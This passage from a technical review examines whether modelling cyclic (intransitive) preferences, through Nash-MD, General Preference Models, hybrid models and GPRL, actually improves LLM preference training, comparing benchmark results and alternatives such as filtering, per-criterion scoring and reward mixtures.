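Munos and colleagues trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts and used PaLM 2 Large, an older Google model, to compare the summaries. Self-play won 49% of comparisons against a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, the best version of Nash-MD won 60%, and a policy trained only to beat the starting model won 15%. These three policies used the same preference function, so the choice of training opponent explains the differences between them. The best version of Nash-MD also beat all 13 other policies, so a single score per policy could have put it first. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with the reward model is not fair, because the quality of the two learned models may differ.

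Zhang and colleagues built artificial preference cycles from UltraFeedback, whose answers have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For example, they labelled A better than B on honesty, B better than C on helpfulness, and C better than A on honesty. The General Preference Model predicted every label correctly in four such datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy was 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

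If the test covers all three pairs of each cycle, a ranking can get at most two thirds of them right, and three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to that ceiling. The experiment shows that the new model can store cycles, but not that it can recognise a cycle on a new prompt, because the datasets were small (216 to 363 items) and the test drew on the same dataset as the training.

Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer that beat the other three. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, plateaued, then rose to 100%. A model would score 75% if it recognised the winner in three of the six pairs and guessed the other three. The hybrid model reached this plateau sooner than a General Preference Model with four coordinates, and the General Preference Model with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle.

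RewardBench tests whether a model scores a better answer above a worse one. Zhang and colleagues raised the average score on this benchmark from 74.85% to 82.29% with Gemma-2B and from 90.56% to 91.90% with Llama-3.1-8B. Each test item has only two answers, so no item contains a cycle. Conflicts between kinds of answer in the training data could still have lowered the Bradley–Terry model's score, but the extra coordinates may also have helped just by making the model more flexible.

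The advantage nearly disappeared on the harder RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four answers. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same data.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model, best version | Hybrid model, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid model's lead on Llama-3.1-8B is smaller than the effects of some unrelated design choices. For example, removing the unit-length rule lowered one version's score by 0.97 points and raised another's by 0.58. Huang and colleagues emphasise the category of questions with several equally good answers, where the hybrid model scored 74.51% and Bradley–Terry 73.53%. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the hybrid model's lead there is probably one question.

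The cyclic part of the hybrid model may not represent only cycles, either. It would if the coordinates averaged zero across answers, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part may have learned some of the ordinary ranking.

A better preference model should also produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with SPPO and with their variant, General Preference Optimization (GPO), which uses log-odds instead of win rates. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval. In each cell, the first number is for the Bradley–Terry model and the second is for the General Preference Model.

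| Training method and size of preference model | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.12%; 45.61% | 40.01%; 36.06% | 2,136; 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.92%; 41.64% | 42.55%; 39.45% | 1,948; 2,385 |
| GPO, 2B | 44.20%; 48.25% | 42.21%; 37.74% | 2,151; 2,582 |
| GPO, 8B | 38.56%; 41.54% | 40.37%; 38.98% | 1,969; 3,249 |

In every row, the General Preference Model won more often but lost its lead after the correction for length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it favours comprehensive answers, which are naturally longer. A simpler explanation, that the more flexible model learned a stronger preference for length, fits the results at least as well. When they also normalised the training updates by length, the corrected win rates were almost equal, at 45.55% and 45.51% after one round.

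Huang and colleagues obtained their best results by giving the cyclic part less weight. Their method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, changes the preference function between rounds. With the setting they used, its formula gives the reward and cyclic parts weights of 2 and 0 in the first round, and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third. With the smaller preference model, this schedule raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval to 44.75%, from 43.00% when training on the fixed hybrid model. Besides playing down cycles, the schedule makes the preferences more decisive by increasing the weight on the reward part, which may also have contributed to the gain.

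### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

The largest reported gain comes from Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Their version replaces the reward with a General Preference Model that has three pairs of coordinates:

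1. The policy generates eight answers to a prompt.
2. For each pair of coordinates separately, the method averages each answer's score against the other seven.
3. It rescales these averages so that all three pairs of coordinates have the same spread within the group.
4. It adds the three results and makes answers with a high total more likely.

A drift controller tracks how much the scores vary on each pair of coordinates. If one pair starts to dominate, the controller lowers its weight and holds the policy closer to the reference model. This is meant to stop the policy from exploiting one feature, such as length, to the detriment of the others.

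The table gives results on AlpacaEval for Llama-3-8B after three passes through the training prompts, using 8B preference and reward models.

| Version | Win rate corrected for length | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward | 41.92% | 1,893 |
| One pair of coordinates | 44.21% | 1,738 |
| Two pairs | 51.86% | 1,671 |
| Three pairs, rescaled together | 52.34% | 2,104 |
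| Three pairs, no drift controller | 52.84% | 1,742 |
| Three pairs, full method | 56.51% | 1,600 |

The version with one pair of coordinates can already represent a rock, paper and scissors cycle, although Umer and colleagues describe it as a Bradley–Terry-style reward. It reduces to Bradley–Terry only if the second coordinate is constant. The step from the first row to the second is therefore the one that makes cycles possible, and it gains 2.3 points. The gain may be even smaller, because an appendix gives the Bradley–Terry baseline as 43.18%. The other 12.3 points came from adding coordinates to a model that could already represent cycles.

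The training step also discards much of the information in a cycle. In a balanced cycle, every answer wins and loses equally, so the averages in step 2 are all zero and the cycle has no effect on the policy. In a group with one each of A, B and C from the running example, the averages rank A first, C second and B third, as the Bradley–Terry fit does. A cycle matters only when the mix of answers changes, since C would come first in a group that was mostly A. The rescaling in step 3 could do harm here, because it can turn tiny differences in a nearly balanced cycle into a full-strength training signal.

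Keeping several qualities separate is a better explanation for the gain. Umer and colleagues prove that their method rejects a policy that improves on one pair of coordinates if it loses enough on the others. The proof uses only a weighted sum, so it would also apply to three ordinary rewards. A fair control would train three such rewards, rescale them separately and add the same drift controller. None of the reported ablations does this, and the GRPO baseline has no drift controller. The baseline's performance also peaked before the third pass, so the comparison uses results from after it had started to decline.

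The full method also scored higher on other tests, with 8.33 against 7.69 on MT-Bench and 37.98 against 35.41 on WildBench, a set of real user requests. These results suggest that a single reward is a poor training signal for open-ended answers, but not that intransitivity is the reason.

### If the cycles are mistakes

The main objection to modelling cycles has four premises:

1. At least one verdict in a cycle is a mistake by the standard that the developer cares about.
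2. The mistake is stable, so it survives the order swap and does not average out with more labels.
3. A flexible preference model learns the whole cycle, including the mistake, while a reward model has to overrule at least one verdict.
4. The policy learns to win according to the model, so it will exploit whatever mistakes the model contains.

If all four are true, a flexible model can predict the judge better and still train a worse policy. Umer and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk when they warn that their method amplifies any bias in the preference model.

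The argument also has to assume that a reward model reverses the *mistaken* preference, but the fitting procedure doesn't ensure this. In the running example, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first, C second and B third. The next table covers the cases where exactly one of the judge's three preferences is wrong.

| Correct ranking | Judge's mistake | Correct winners, reward model | Correct winners, cyclic model | Best answer, reward policy | Best answer, equilibrium policy |
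|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | always | 1/6 of the time |
| C, A, B | B over C | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | never | 2/3 of the time |
| B, C, A | A over B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | never | 1/6 of the time |

The cyclic model is never worse at picking winners, and it is much better in the last row. That row is the least plausible, though, because the judge would have to be wrong about its strongest preference. In the other two rows, the reward policy is right if the mistake is C over A, and the equilibrium policy is usually right if the mistake is B over C. We can't tell from the verdicts alone which preference is the mistake, because the judge is equally confident in both.

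The objection also applies only to mistakes that create cycles, which a fixed bonus for length does not.

One can defend keeping cycles by rejecting the first premise. If rigour, vividness and richness are all legitimate criteria and there is no correct way to weight them against each other, the earlier cycle built from them contains no mistake, and a reward model would impose a ranking that nobody chose.

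Munos and colleagues make a similar argument using three groups of people and three answers. The first group prefers the second answer to the first, the second group prefers the first answer to the third, and the third group prefers the third answer to the second. Each group is otherwise indifferent. If the groups make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population, the policy with the highest reward always produces the first answer. If the first group is instead slightly larger than the others, that policy always produces the second answer. The equilibrium produces each answer about a third of the time in both cases, so a small change in the population has only a small effect.

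This is a good argument for a population, where different people are entitled to different preferences, but it is weaker for a single AI judge. The judge's cycle may come from choosing on quality when the difference in quality is large and on length when it is small, which few developers would call a legitimate standard. Even when the criteria are legitimate, randomising between answers does not match them to users' needs, so someone who needs rigour gets the most rigorous answer only by chance.

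### Alternatives to modelling the cycles

**Filtering** removes verdicts that disagree with the best-fitting ranking. This makes sense if most of those verdicts are mistakes, which a developer can check against careful human labels. When Yu and colleagues filtered their data, consistency improved far more than agreement with people did. Filtering has the same weakness as the reward model in the table above, because the ranking may keep a mistaken verdict and discard a correct one.

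Scoring each criterion separately shows where a cycle comes from. In the example of rigour, vividness and richness, giving 3, 2 and 1 points for best, middle and worst gives each answer a total of 6, so the cycle becomes a tie. If rigour counts for 50%, vividness for 30% and richness for 20%, the weighted totals are 2.3 for A, 1.9 for B and 1.8 for C. The weights decide the ranking, so the developer has to choose them openly instead of letting the mix of pairs in the dataset determine them. This approach depends on the judge being consistent within each criterion. If its verdicts on rigour alone form cycles, conflicts between criteria can't fully explain the problem.

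Absolute scores avoid cycles because the judge rates one answer at a time, and numbers can always be ordered. This is true even if the scores are inaccurate. For example, if a judge gives most answers 8 out of 10, its preferences are transitive, but its scores are nearly useless for choosing between those answers. Absolute scores would be the better choice if they predicted human preferences on new pairs at least as well as the swap-averaged comparisons did, especially on the pairs that form cycles.

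A mixture of rewards models the judge as a "parliament of thoughts", a term from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Mixtures predicted some held-out choices better than a single reward did, but they cannot produce the running example because its three probabilities sum to 2.1, which violates the triangle inequality.

Even when a mixture fits, pairwise verdicts may not reveal its components. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that hidden types of annotator cannot be identified from comparisons of two answers, and that rankings of at least three are necessary. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, while another ranks them A, C, B half the time and B, C, A the other half. Both judges would prefer either answer in any pair half the time, but a single ranking of all three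 from each judge would tell them apart.

The table lists results that would favour each approach. All of them assume swap-averaged preferences and enough repeated verdicts to rule out sampling noise.

| Approach | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Model the cycles | Careful human judges, comparing the same pairs, produce the same cycles | The cycles change when the prompt is reworded |
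| Filter the labels | The removed verdicts agree with people less often than the rest | Agreement with people is the same for removed and kept verdicts |
| Score criteria separately | Verdicts on each criterion are transitive, and only the overall verdicts form cycles | Cycles appear within a single criterion |
| Use absolute scores | Scores predict human choices on new pairs as well as comparisons do | Many answers tie although people clearly prefer one |
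| Use a mixture of rewards | Preferences satisfy the triangle inequality, and rankings of three answers fall into a few clear types | The three probabilities around a cycle sum to more than 2 |

A developer can test more directly whether cycles explain a gain in training by using the hybrid model of Huang and colleagues, which has separate reward and cyclic parts. The developer would first have to move any ordinary ranking information from the cyclic part into the reward part, as the Hodge decomposition does, and then train one policy on both parts and another on the reward part alone. If human judges rated the two policies equally, the cycles would have added nothing useful.
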